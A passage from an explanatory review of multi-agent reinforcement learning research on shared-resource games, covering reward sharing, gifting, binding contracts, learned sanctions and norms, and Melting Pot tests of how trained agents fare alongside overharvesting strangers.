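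The mixed and uniform populations differed in their average target as well as in diversity. The mixed populations had averages from 15° to 75°, whereas two-thirds of the uniform ones were at 0° or 90°. The only average they share is 45°, where the mixed populations collected 764 and the uniform ones 666. That gap is less than half the standard deviation among the mixed populations. The low median for uniform populations probably comes largely from the altruists, since the other two uniform types shared their rewards fairly evenly. Training uniform populations at 75° would be a better test. McKee and colleagues do have some evidence that diversity helps, since among mixed populations with a high average target, a wider spread of targets went with slightly higher medians.

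Over 100 episodes in one successful population with an average target of 75°, individual agents with higher targets ate fewer endangered apples, or ate them later. This comes closer to measuring restraint directly than anything in the commons game, but an agent that never goes near an endangered apple gets the same perfect score as one that stands beside it and doesn't eat it.

Agents with higher targets also stayed further from the others, which prevented crowds from stripping one patch after another. McKee and colleagues call this a convention, but the link between an agent's own target and its distance could equally be explained by a fixed habit. Since the agents met new partners in every episode, one could test for a convention by checking whether the same agent kept a greater distance in groups where the others did too.

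### Rewarding everyone for the group's total

If sharing matters so much, rewarding every agent for the group's total harvest might be simpler. In the reviews that NIPS (2018) published with the Harvest paper, one anonymous reviewer asked why a designer who controls all the agents shouldn't do this.

Rewarding each agent with the group's total would correct the incentive. For example, if three empty squares in Harvest depend on an isolated apple, the future harvest from leaving it is worth 1.485 apples to the group, compared with 1 for eating it now. A selfish agent's equal share of that future harvest is only 0.297 apples, so it eats the apple. An agent that receives the group's total should leave it.

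But the agent still has to learn this from experience, and rewarding it with the group's total makes that harder. If four agents are eating while the fifth does nothing, the fifth gets the same reward as they do, and its learning algorithm may credit that reward to doing nothing. This is called the lazy agent problem. Hughes and colleagues point out that such misleading rewards become a bigger problem as the group grows. Sharing rewards also doesn't shorten the delay before an apple fails to regrow.

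*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the same trade-off more generally: shared rewards promote cooperation but can produce lazy agents, while individual rewards can pull agents away from the team's goal. McKee and colleagues saw something similar among altruistic agents. Although these agents did not receive the group's total, their altruistic rewards led most of them to leave the harvest to a few.

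Hughes and colleagues add that an agent trained on the group's total earnings adapts too closely to its particular partners, and that in practice nobody may know the total, for example because users keep their earnings private. Privacy would also be a problem for their own envious agents, which need to see everyone's earnings. Hughes and colleagues also object that a shared reward assumes the altruism they were trying to explain. This last objection matters to a scientist studying how cooperation arises, but much less to an engineer who only wants to stop machines from depleting a resource.

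### Paying each other

Agents can also share rewards by choice. In the example of the isolated apple, an agent that leaves it gives up about 0.70 in reward, while the other four gain about 1.19 between them. The four could give the agent enough of their gain to make up for its loss and still be better off.

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a beam for making such payments. They call their game Harvest, but it uses the time-out beam of the 2017 commons game, with ten agents trained by DQN. A gift is worth 1, split equally among all the other agents within the beam's range. Lupu and Precup compared three ways of funding it:

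- Under zero-sum gifting, the giver loses 1 for each gift.
- With a fixed budget, each agent can give 40 gifts per episode at no cost to itself.
- With a replenishable budget, an agent earns one free gift for every two apples it collects.

They also trained agents without gifts. These agents depleted the apples and later recovered by tagging one another, much as agents did in the original 2017 experiment. The curves average over four sets of training parameters, so the evidence for recovery is stronger than it would be from the original experiment and Caftory and colleagues' single run alone.

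With either kind of budget, the collapse was as deep and as long as it was without gifts, lasting from roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500. Zero-sum agents had only a small dip and reached their best performance at about episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

Lupu and Precup found that much of the effect came from agents learning to tag rivals accurately, rather than from agents rewarding each other for conserving apples. The agents' random actions early in training include many accidental gifts. Under the zero-sum rule, each gift reduces the giver's reward by 1 if anyone is in range, so the agents learned to tag whoever was in front of them to avoid giving reward away. By the time apples became scarce, they were already accurate with the beam. They used it about a quarter as often as agents without gifts during most of the period when the latter were struggling, yet kept more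 rivals off the field.

Lupu and Precup also tested saved copies of the agents with both beams disabled. Among copies saved between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, the zero-sum agents harvested more sustainably than the others and sometimes left isolated apples unpicked. Lupu and Precup believe that gifts had encouraged this restraint. The restraint didn't last, and by the end of training all the groups exhausted the apples if they could not tag.

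Gifting also fell to almost nothing. A selfish agent does best to accept gifts and give none. The agents couldn't tell one another apart, so they had no way to reward a generous neighbour or stop giving to a stingy one. They also couldn't single out a careful harvester for a gift if a greedy one stood in the same beam. One could test whether the gifts encouraged restraint by deducting reward from agents that use the gift beam near others, without passing that reward to anyone. If the agents learned just as quickly to tag and to spare isolated apples, receiving gifts played no part in that learning.

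Gifts may work better in other games. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) explains that one agent's gift can reduce another's risk, and so encourage it to try an action that is rewarded only if both cooperate. This helps in an Assurance game, but an agent near an isolated apple is again tempted to eat it as soon as the gifts stop.

In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), agents give away fractions of their rewards instead of fixed gifts. Agent i receives

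$$r_i^{\text{tot}} = \sum_j w_{ji}\, r_j$$

where w_ji is the fraction of agent j's reward that goes to agent i, and the fractions that each agent hands out, including what it keeps, add up to 1. For the isolated apple, one can work out how generous the agents would have to be. An agent that eats the apple keeps some fraction of 1, while if all five share alike, leaving it is worth 0.297 to each. Eating therefore pays unless agents give away more than about 70% of what they earn.

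### Binding contracts

In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) let agents voluntarily agree to transfers of reward. The transfers take place automatically under stated conditions, so an agent cannot back out of one it has promised.

For example, the five users around the isolated apple might agree that whoever eats it pays the others 0.8 in total. (This contract and its numbers are an illustration, not one of the paper's experiments.) Under the contract, eating the apple brings 0.2, less than the 0.297 from leaving it, so nobody eats it and nobody pays. Without the contract, each user has a one-in-five chance of getting the apple first, which is also worth 0.2. So all five gain by signing, provided the contract takes effect only if everyone signs. If four could bind themselves without the fifth, the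 fifth would do better to refuse and eat the apple.

When an agent breaks such a contract, the reward it gives up stays within the group, whereas a fine in Harvest destroys 51 units of reward. The contract's penalty can also be much smaller than the fine, because the offender is certain to incur it.

Haupt and colleagues prove that if agents can observe the full state of the game and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium, not just some, is best for the group. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent would gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. When agents see only part of the state, a richer choice of contracts still leads to higher welfare.

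Learning agents are not guaranteed to find a good contract. They have to explore more when there are more contracts to choose from, and an agent that tries a bad one may learn to avoid contracts altogether. Haupt and colleagues developed a training method to deal with exploration, and tested it in simple one-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a common-pool resource.

Contracts resemble the agreements in Ostrom's successful communities more closely than gifts do, since users consent to a rule before it binds them. But those communities also had to watch for offenders and punish them. In the contract experiments, the simulation does both without error and without effort from the agents, who may have chosen the rule but don't enforce it on one another.

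### Whether the designer has put the restraint in

One possible objection is that these experiments show only that agents behave less selfishly when researchers make them less selfish. The fishing agents with a shared counter are a useful contrast. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* distinguishes its method from reward shaping, which adds a term to an agent's reward, because the method changes only what the agents can observe.

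The objection is strongest against the altruists in HarvestPatch. They were rewarded for letting others have the apples, and most of them did. It is weaker against the single envious agent in Harvest. Nobody rewarded that agent for saving apples or told it to use the beam, and the four selfish agents had no social preferences. If those four held back, they learned to because of the fines.

Hughes and colleagues reply that they took the preference, inequity aversion, from research on people. In the Dictator game, where one person decides how much of a sum to give to an anonymous stranger, most people give between 10% and 50%, although a purely selfish person would give nothing. Economists have also used inequity aversion to explain behaviour in many other laboratory games. If agents given this common human motive protect a resource because of it, the designer has learned something about the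 motive's effects.

This is a good defence of using inequity aversion, but not of the particular amounts. Hughes and colleagues chose α = 5 and β = 0.05 because those values worked best, not because anyone had measured them in people. They acknowledge that the mix of envious, guilty and selfish agents is another setting the designer has to get right. One NIPS reviewer thought the results looked "cherry-picking", but did not repeat this complaint after Hughes and colleagues replied, and adjusted the paper's score. Evidence that envy protects the apples across the range of values found in people would be more convincing than results from one well-chosen pair.

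The human evidence also doesn't explain how the preference could arise or persist among agents that start without it. Guilt looks fragile, because a selfish agent can exploit guilty neighbours, and Hughes and colleagues found that guilt works only when a large share of the group feels it. Envy is harder to judge. A fine takes 1 from the envious agent's reward and 50 from its target's, so the envious agent may end up with more reward than the agents it punishes. But a selfish agent that never offends would do better still, since it would benefit from the protected apples without giving up reward to fine others. Another reviewer asked how much each type earned in mixed populations, as evolution would favour whichever earned more. Hughes and colleagues left open whether inequity aversion would evolve.

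## Can agents learn a rule from being sanctioned?

The envious agent in Harvest fined whoever was ahead, regardless of how they had got there. To enforce a norm, agents instead have to punish conduct and agree on which conduct to punish, and some of them have to give up reward to do the punishing. Researchers have mostly studied these requirements separately, building some of them into a simulation and letting the agents learn the rest.

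### Who pays for punishment

Suppose an agent in Harvest fines a neighbour for eating an isolated apple that three empty squares depend on, and the neighbour then leaves the next such apple alone. The future harvest from that apple is worth 0.297 to each of the five agents, by the earlier arithmetic. Issuing the fine reduces the punisher's reward by 1, so it has to prevent four such offences before the punisher gains from it. The three bystanders get the same benefit without giving up any reward, which is the second-order free-rider problem again.

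Early in training, agents fire their fining beams at random. Because these fines hit careful and greedy neighbours alike, they can't teach anyone restraint, yet they immediately reduce the firing agent's reward. A selfish agent therefore learns to stop fining before the group's fines become selective enough to deter greedy harvesting. This is probably why the selfish populations in HarvestPatch gave up fining so early.

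In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a foraging game where an agent that hits another with a beam loses 20 points and the target loses 35. Some populations had no rules, and others had rules that made certain punishments profitable. All the populations soon learned to stop hitting agents that had broken no rule, and those without rules, which had no reason to use the beam at all, stopped fastest.

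### A taboo that pays its enforcers

Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, look for berries of many colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, and berries grow back so quickly that the agents don't compete for them. One colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent starts to get only 1 point per berry.

Even a fairly impatient agent should avoid the poison if it knows what the poison does. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that eats a berry every ten steps would gain only 4 points from eating the poison and lose future points worth about 11 after discounting. But by the time the loss begins, the agent has eaten about ten other berries and has no easy way to tell which one caused it. Without a rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poison.

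Köster and colleagues then made it taboo to eat the poisonous berry. An agent that eats one becomes "marked", changing to a colour that the other agents can see but it can't. Hitting any agent with the beam still loses the shooter 20 points, but hitting a marked one also earns 35, for a net gain of 15.

Punishment in effect transfers points from the offender to the enforcer. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where a law speaker declared which acts were unlawful and ordinary citizens could seize an outlaw's property. The enforcer gains the equivalent of nearly four berries. The offender loses 35 points, so eating a taboo berry is worthwhile only if the chance of punishment is below about 11%. The group loses 20 points with each correct punishment and 55 with each mistaken one.

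The agents learned to punish before they learned to comply. Punishment of marked agents rose at first, then fell as agents ate fewer taboo berries. After the initial learning, groups with the taboo spent less time poisoned and earned more total reward than groups without it, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment.

Agents can therefore learn to enforce and obey a rule if the designer supplies both the rule and the motive to punish. However, this game has no common-pool resource, since nobody can deplete the berries. An agent that obeys the taboo avoids a mistake and ends up better off even if the others don't obey it. Overharvesting can benefit the agent that does it, so a taboo against it would have to overcome that incentive as well as the agent's ignorance of the harm.

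### Practice on a pointless rule

In a third version, the researchers added a taboo on a harmless berry. Agents give up good food and spend points punishing one another for eating it, for no apparent benefit. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, had called such norms "silly rules". In their earlier simulation, groups with enough silly rules that placed little burden on members were better at keeping those members when confidence in enforcement fell, because the rules gave members more chances to see whether the group was still enforcing its rules.

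Köster and colleagues found a different benefit, which was higher rewards midway through training. They trained 15 populations with each set of rules for a billion steps and compared total rewards in ten equal periods. Groups with the pointless rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods. The reported test statistics imply gaps of about 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 times the standard deviation across populations. Only the gaps in the fourth and fifth periods remain significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

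The extra taboo gives agents more offenders to practise punishing. To punish an offender, an agent has to recognise the mark, chase the marked agent and aim the beam, whichever berry the offender ate. An agent that learns this for one taboo can do it for the other. Compliance doesn't transfer this way, because learning to avoid pink berries doesn't help an agent avoid teal ones. But the extra practice makes punishment quicker and more certain, so offenders can more easily learn which berry caused it.

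To check this explanation, the researchers took agents out of the group at various points in training and put each one in a room with only one object for up to 30 steps, with learning turned off. Agents trained with the pointless rule punished a marked agent more readily and were better at avoiding the poisonous berry.

Among populations with only the useful taboo, the more readily a population's agents punished marked agents early in training, the less they ate the poisonous berry later (a correlation of −0.86). Among populations with both taboos, the correlation was −0.46 and not statistically significant, perhaps because nearly all these populations punished readily and avoided the poison.

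The benefit of the pointless rule depends on the setting. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), a preprint of this work, varied the number of players from 6 to 10, the number of berry types from 16 to 28 and the poison's delay from 50 to 150 steps. The rule tended to help more in larger groups and when the poison was harder to identify, but not consistently, and it helped most with eight players. Some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but none with both taboos did.

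Enforcement transfers so easily here partly because breaking either taboo produces the same mark, so an enforcer doesn't need to know that there are two rules. Giving each taboo its own mark would show how much of the benefit remains when agents have to recognise the offences separately. Another useful test would be to remove the pointless rule halfway through training. If practice is the whole explanation, the agents should keep their skill at enforcement and no longer lose reward because of the pointless taboo.

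### Learning what the group punishes

Köster and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that they had not shown norms emerging, because the game's rules fixed which berries were taboo. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the agents work out what to punish.

Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, the game records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent receives all the records, but not the others' rewards or policies. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the records to gossip, or to a shared database of occasions when drivers honked at each other.

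Each agent uses the records to train a classifier, a neural network that estimates from a single picture whether the group would disapprove of the agent in view. Firing is much rarer than holding fire, but training gives the two kinds of record equal total weight, so the classifier should label a situation as disapproved when agents fire in it more often than average. For example, if agents fire at 2% of opportunities overall but at 3% when the target is grey, a well-trained classifier will label grey agents as disapproved.

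An agent then receives an extra reward, Ω, that depends on whether its punishments agree with its own classifier:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it fires and the classifier predicts disapproval} \\ -\beta & \text{if it fires and the classifier predicts approval} \\ 0 & \text{if it holds fire} \end{cases}$$

Rewarding agents for punishing in line with the group can turn a slight tendency into a rule. If agents happen to fire a little more at grey neighbours, the classifiers learn this pattern and every agent starts to earn a bonus for doing the same. Grey agents then get hit more often and learn to avoid whatever turns them grey. The designer doesn't reward compliance or decide what the group will punish.

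The researchers stopped training the classifiers after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When they kept training them in one of the games, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell back. They suggest that a classifier may forget how to treat an offence once nobody commits it. It may also learn to treat cooperation as an offence if cooperative agents keep being punished by accident. Human groups have a similar problem if newcomers never see anyone punished, but people can tell each other the rule.

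### Two games about contributing

In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field with 384 places for red, green or blue berries. Agents can replant a place in another colour, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. All the agents would benefit from a field of one colour, but the two halves favour different colours, and every agent has an incentive to eat rather than plant. An agent takes on the colour it plants, and eating may turn it grey, so a grey agent usually isn't contributing.

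The other game, a version of Cleanup, has two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster when agents concentrate on removing one kind, so they again have to agree on what to do and then share the work.

A first hit from the beam freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit within 50 steps deducts 10 points and removes the target for another 25 steps. The baseline A3C agents received no bonus for punishing in line with the group.

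Vinitsky and colleagues trained 20 groups in the berry game and 10 in the pollution game. With the classifier and bonus, the most common berry colour covered more than half the field on average, and the agents collected more reward than the baseline agents in both games. These totals subtract the reward lost from getting hit and exclude the bonuses. The researchers show the gains as learning curves and give no summary number. The agents fired about as often as the baseline agents in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so the gains did not come from fighting less.

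Agents were also more likely to hit neighbours that were grey or planted a rival colour than those that planted the leading colour. This is evidence of a norm, though not from the strict comparison recommended in the first section. A grey agent has recently eaten, so it is probably close to berries, and an agent may fire at it to get them. But the baseline agents had the same reason to compete, so competition alone doesn't explain why the classifier agents punished departures from the group's choice more than the baseline agents did.

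The records don't have to be public for the method to work. When agents in the pollution game trained their classifiers only on sanctions they saw themselves, they did worse than with public records but better than the baseline. The exact size of the bonus mattered little. In the berry game, agents got 0.2 points (a fifth of a berry) for an approved punishment and lost 0.4 for a disapproved one. Such a small bonus may be enough because firing takes an agent only a little time, whereas a fine in the poison game is 20 points.

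The dilemma in both games is about supplying the resource, so neither tests whether agents will limit how much they take. Eating a berry does no lasting damage because its place stays planted in the same colour. In the pollution game, apple growth depends on the pollution, not on how many apples are left.

### Inferring a rule by watching

People often learn a rule without seeing anyone break it. A visitor who notices that nobody picks apples from the trees along a road may conclude that picking them is forbidden. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that reason this way.

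Each agent starts with a list of 68 possible rules, such as "don't take an apple from someone else's property" or "if you are a cleaner and the river is more than 30% dirty, clean it". It assumes that the others want apples but may all be obeying some of these rules. For each rule, it works out how such agents would act if the rule held, and updates its belief by Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{rule} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{rule}) \times P(\text{rule})$$

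When a learner sees an agent walk past a ripe apple on a neighbour's land, it raises its estimate that a property rule exists, because an agent that only wanted apples would be unlikely to do that. Each rule starts with a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If each observed action is twice as likely with the rule as without it, nine observations raise the odds to 512 to 19, or about 96%. The learner starts to obey a rule once its probability passes 95%. It updates each rule's probability separately, because considering every combination of 68 rules would take far too much computation.

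The agents obey rules because the designers built in a penalty. An agent that violates a prohibition it believes in loses 1 point, the same amount it gains from an apple. The agents don't punish each other, so they can share a rule but don't enforce it.

In the main experiment, a learner joined three experienced agents that followed five rules. Apples regrew much as in the commons game, but more slowly as the river became dirty, so agents could ruin the orchards by overharvesting or by neglecting to clean the river. After 300 steps, the learner had learned 83% of the rules on average. Agents that learn norms from sanctions by trial and error need millions of steps, but Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents had large advantages. They could see everything, had a model of how the world worked, and started with a list of possible rules that included the true ones.

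The learner also came to believe in many rules that the others weren't following, and only 32% of the rules it accepted were correct. Some of the false rules overlapped with true ones, and others came from mistaking a side effect for a rule. For example, because the cleaner kept the river clean, the learner never saw anyone move when the river was very dirty, and concluded that moving then was forbidden. The learner also tended to reject a real rule, that the farmer must pay the cleaner, because the farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed.

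With the five rules in force, few orchards dried up and the group's reward kept rising, whereas the orchards dried up quickly without the rules. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested some of the rules separately, the duties to clean the river produced most of the benefit. The ban on taking apples from thin patches, the rule closest to restraint in the commons game, had little effect. They suggest that the apples agents passed up offset the apples the ban saved for later.

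### How newcomers pick up the rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also gave agents limited lifespans. In a group of six, three agents already knew the rules, and whenever an agent died, a newcomer who didn't know them replaced it. This is close to the turnover test in the first section, except that residents could only set an example, not punish.

Newcomers learned the prohibitions even when agents lived for only 50 steps. They could learn them from all five other agents, which obeyed them nearly all the time. Duties disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps. Each duty applied to one role, which only two agents had, so a newcomer could learn it from only one other agent.

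The way agents handled uncertainty may have made this worse. Every ten steps, each agent chose again which rules to obey, and was more likely to choose rules it believed in strongly. An agent could therefore set off to clean the river and give up on the way. Others then saw less cleaning, believed in the duty less and cleaned less themselves. Eventually all the agents forgot their duties, including those that had once carried them out. Punishing agents for neglecting the river might have stopped this decline by showing newcomers that the duty still existed when nobody was performing it.

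*NormGym* (2026) is a set of simulated communities in which a newcomer has its own task and must discover a hidden norm, both from how residents behave and from public sanctions against itself or others. Some of the norms concern how to share a contested resource. The norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a newcomer can't simply rely on familiar human customs.

### What the designers supplied

The three sets of experiments leave different parts of a norm for the agents to learn:

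| Study | Can harvesting deplete the resource? | The rule | Motive to punish | Motive to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | No | Supplied | Supplied | Fear of punishment, learned |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | No | Learned | Supplied | Fear of punishment, learned |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Yes | Inferred from a supplied list | None, as nobody punishes | Supplied |

None of these studies tests whether learning agents will punish one another for depleting a shared stock. The obvious next experiment is to put Vinitsky and colleagues' agents in Harvest, but they would probably struggle because their classifier works from a single image. An agent in Harvest looks the same whether it has just eaten an isolated apple or one from a thick patch. The classifier worked in the berry and pollution games because agents changed colour according to what they had recently done. Vinitsky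 and colleagues acknowledge that it needs such a visible cue, and suggest training it on short video clips instead.

An experimenter could also mark agents in Harvest that eat isolated apples, but this would come close to giving them the rule. A fairer test would colour each agent by how many apples were near the last one it ate. The group could then learn to punish agents that ate isolated apples, agents that ate from thick patches, or nobody in particular.

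### Useless and harmful rules

A group that learns its own rules may learn bad ones. In Allelopathic Harvest, no agent prefers blue berries, but if agents happen to plant blue early and punish those that don't plant, the classifiers learn to classify planting blue as approved behavior. Vinitsky and colleagues don't count how many of their 20 groups ended up this way, but they write that blue outcomes are clearly visible in their plots and help explain why results varied so much between runs.

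Leaving out the time agents spend planting and punishing, a group with a blue norm scores about a third lower than it could, but still much higher than a group with no agreement. If every place is empty and ready to regrow, the game's growth rule gives a field of one colour about 0.37 new berries per step. Those berries are worth 0.37 points if the field is blue, and about 0.55 if it is red and both halves of the group eat equally. An even mix of the three colours grows only a third as many berries, worth at most 0.20 points. The blue norm is also hard to leave, because an agent that starts planting red on its own slows the growth of blue and gets punished for it.

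Game theorists call this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium, in which everyone acts on a shared signal and nobody gains by ignoring it. A traffic light is the usual example. The signal can be arbitrary, and the theory alone doesn't determine which one a group will adopt. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) tries to connect this theory and the evolutionary study of norms with experiments such as those by Vinitsky and colleagues.

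Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put together three agents that initially believed in none of the 68 rules, and let them try out rules and watch one another. Over time, the agents converged on a shared set. The paper lists the ten most common rules across 13 runs, with figures such as "0.61%" that seem to be fractions rather than percentages (8/13 is 0.615). If so, a duty for one role to clean the river emerged in eight runs, as did a rule against moving when the river is more than 55% dirty, which could stop agents from going to clean it. A rule against moving while facing east emerged in six.

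A rule against taking an apple with no other apples nearby emerged in about five runs. This is the restraint needed in the commons game, but the agents seem to have learned it in much the same way as the rule about facing east. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute the useless rules to the built-in penalty for breaking a rule, which keeps agents obeying whatever they believe the rule to be. They expect better rules from agents that consider whether a rule is worth following. Such agents would also notice when breaking a good rule benefited them, and some agent would again have to give up some of its own reward to punish them. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) replaces the fixed list with rules that language-model agents propose and vote on.

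## Does restraint survive contact with agents who overharvest?

Researchers tested most of the agents described so far with their training partners. In such a group, each agent may leave the last apple in a patch because the others have always left it too, so these tests don't show how the agents would respond if one of them took it.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tests trained agents alongside unfamiliar ones. It gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and can't know whether they will be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' cars or most of the traffic, so the cars have to cope with both.

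### How Melting Pot works

Researchers can train a group of agents on one of Melting Pot's maps in any way they like. The trained agents then play on the same map with "background" agents they have never met, and neither group learns during this test. Leibo and colleagues trained the background agents beforehand, often with extra rewards for a particular habit such as tagging.

In a resident test, the trained agents outnumber the strangers, and in a visitor test the strangers are usually the majority. A "universalization" test fills every place with copies of one trained agent to find out what would happen if every agent behaved that way.

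The result of a test is the average reward of the trained agents, leaving out whatever the strangers earn. Leibo and colleagues rescale it so that they can compare different games:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

R is the trained agents' average reward, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest averages that any kind of agent got in that test. The lowest usually comes from agents that act at random, and the highest usually comes from an "exploiter", an agent that trained selfishly against the same strangers.

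### Three commons maps

Melting Pot includes three versions of the commons game, each with sixteen players. Apples regrow more slowly than in either the 2017 game or Harvest. At each step, an empty square has a 0.025 chance of regrowing an apple if there are three or more apples within two squares, 0.005 if there are two, 0.001 if there is one, and zero if there are none. At the 0.001 rate, an apple takes an average of 1,000 steps to regrow, which is the length of an episode.

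On the open map, anyone can reach every patch, so a patch survives only if everyone nearby spares its last apple. On the closed map, the apples are in rooms with one entrance, so a single agent can defend a room by tagging whoever comes in. On the partnership map, each room has two entrances, so two agents have to guard one each and trust each other not to strip the apples they share.

Leibo and colleagues needed strangers that would make good partners on the third map, but knew from earlier work that the necessary trust was hard to train. Instead, they penalised the strangers during training for crossing the middle of a room. The strangers learned not to cross it, and each one guarded its own entrance and looked after its own half. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that these agents don't understand trust in any general way. The agents defend small territories, and this happens to help a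 neighbour.

### What two strangers do to sixteen players

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. Some agents learned from their own rewards and others from the group's average. The table shows the average number of apples each V-MPO agent collected under test. All the strangers it lists for the open and partnership maps overharvest and tag readily.

| Map and company | Selfish | Group-rewarded | Random |
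|---|---|---|---|
| Open, own group | 16.3 | 65.7 | 30.0 |
| Open, 2 strangers | 16.2 | 24.5 | 10.1 |
| Open, 6 strangers | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.3 |
| Closed, own group | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.3 |
| Closed, 2 strangers | 96.8 | 26.0 | 0.2 |
| Closed, 6 strangers | 91.4 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| Partnership, own group | 21.1 | 45.3 | 0.2 |
| Partnership, 2 strangers | 24.8 | 49.5 | 0.3 |
| Partnership, 6 strangers | 38.7 | 52.1 | 0.1 |

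On the open map, the selfish agents collected about 16 apples each whoever they played with, including strangers, probably because they stripped the field early and shared what had been there at the start. Their harvest was already low. After a billion steps of training, they collected about half as many apples as agents that moved at random.

The group-rewarded agents collected four times as much among themselves, so they had learned to keep the apples growing. But two strangers among sixteen players cut the group-rewarded agents' harvest by 63%, and six cut it by 80%. With two strangers, they still did better than selfish agents would have, but with six they did worse. Agents trained with A3C on group rewards lost even more, falling from 51.2 apples to 16.4 with two strangers and 5.5 with six.

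The strangers could have done this damage by eating the apples that the others spared, which would be exploitation, or by tagging the others off the field. Data on the strangers' own harvest would help distinguish these explanations. Leibo and colleagues found that strangers generally earned more among group-rewarded agents than among selfish ones, but that comparison excludes resident tests, which include both open-map tests with strangers.

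The closed map gives the opposite result. Selfish V-MPO agents kept 92% of their harvest with six strangers present, and still collected 81.2 apples each when twelve of the sixteen players were strangers. Group-rewarded agents collected 4.7 in that test. An agent that holds a room doesn't depend on anyone else's restraint, so it loses little when the others have none. (The strangers on this map also harvest fairly carefully once they hold a room, which makes the test milder.)

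The 2017 experiments with walls did not settle whether walls save apples or only determine who gets them. In these figures, selfish agents collected three to six times as much per head on the closed map as on the open one, depending on the algorithm. This suggests that walls with one entrance protect the resource, though the comparison is rough because the maps may differ in how many apples they can grow.

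On the partnership map, group-rewarded agents did slightly better with aggressive strangers than without them. They did badly with good partners, collecting 12.5 apples each when half the players were good partners and 4.6 when twelve were. Selfish V-MPO agents collected 28.3 and 35.1 in the same two tests, even though Leibo and colleagues had designed those tests to require trust. This is probably because good partners tag intruders, so an agent that starts outside a room has to fight its way in, and the selfish agents were better at that. If so, an agent can score well either by raiding a well-kept room or by helping to maintain it.

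Rescaling hides some of this. With two strangers on the open map, no other kind of agent beat the group-rewarded V-MPO agents, so they score a perfect 1 despite losing most of their harvest. The exploiter, meant to mark the top of the scale, collected 16.1 apples and would score 0.42. Leibo and colleagues explain that exploiters fail here because they maximise their own reward in a game that requires cooperation.

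### Strangers that never tag

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) reduced the commons maps to seven players and revised the strangers. On the open map, five trained agents now meet two strangers that overharvest. In one test the strangers tag readily, and in the other they are "pacifists" that never tag because their training penalised it. Any harm the pacifists cause must come from what they eat or from how the trained agents respond to them.

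Agapiou and colleagues say that in both tests, the five should harvest sustainably and tag the strangers whenever they come too close to a patch. Across all of Melting Pot's games, group-rewarded agents did worse than selfish ones, partly because of the lazy agent problem, but they did best on the open and partnership maps. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that to do well everywhere, an algorithm would have to produce agents that balance self-interest and concern for others according to the circumstances.

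### Agents that allow for one another's learning

Unlike independent learners, agents trained with "opponent shaping" algorithms account for the other agents' learning and try to influence it. The first such algorithm, LOLA (2018), simulated how another agent's policy would change after its next update. That takes a lot of computation, and Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) developed a simpler version in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* that they could apply to Melting Pot's open commons.

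Their method changes one quantity in PPO. An action's advantage is how much more reward an agent can expect after taking it than it would expect on average in the same situation. PPO makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative ones less likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent i's advantage at step t with

$$A^{*}_{i,t} = A_{i,t} + \beta\gamma \left(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_{i,k}\right) \sum_{j \neq i} A_{j,t}$$

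*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives this form for more than two players. The sum in brackets adds up the agent's own past advantages, weighting older ones less, so it is positive if things have gone better for the agent than it expected. The last sum measures how good the current step is for all the other agents. The number β sets the strength of the whole term.

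An agent that has done well so far therefore learns to do more of what helps the others. If it has done badly, the sign flips and it learns to do less. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to language models, notes that after a bad history the extra term directly opposes the other agent's objective.

Duque and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that each agent tries to maximise its own return and chooses an action more often when it expects a higher return from it. Suppose Ben does something that helps Anna. If she then does something that benefits him, he will learn to value his action more and will repeat it. So Anna gains in the long run by rewarding Ben after he has helped her and withholding benefits after he has hurt her. The rule therefore multiplies Ben's present advantage by Anna's past advantages.

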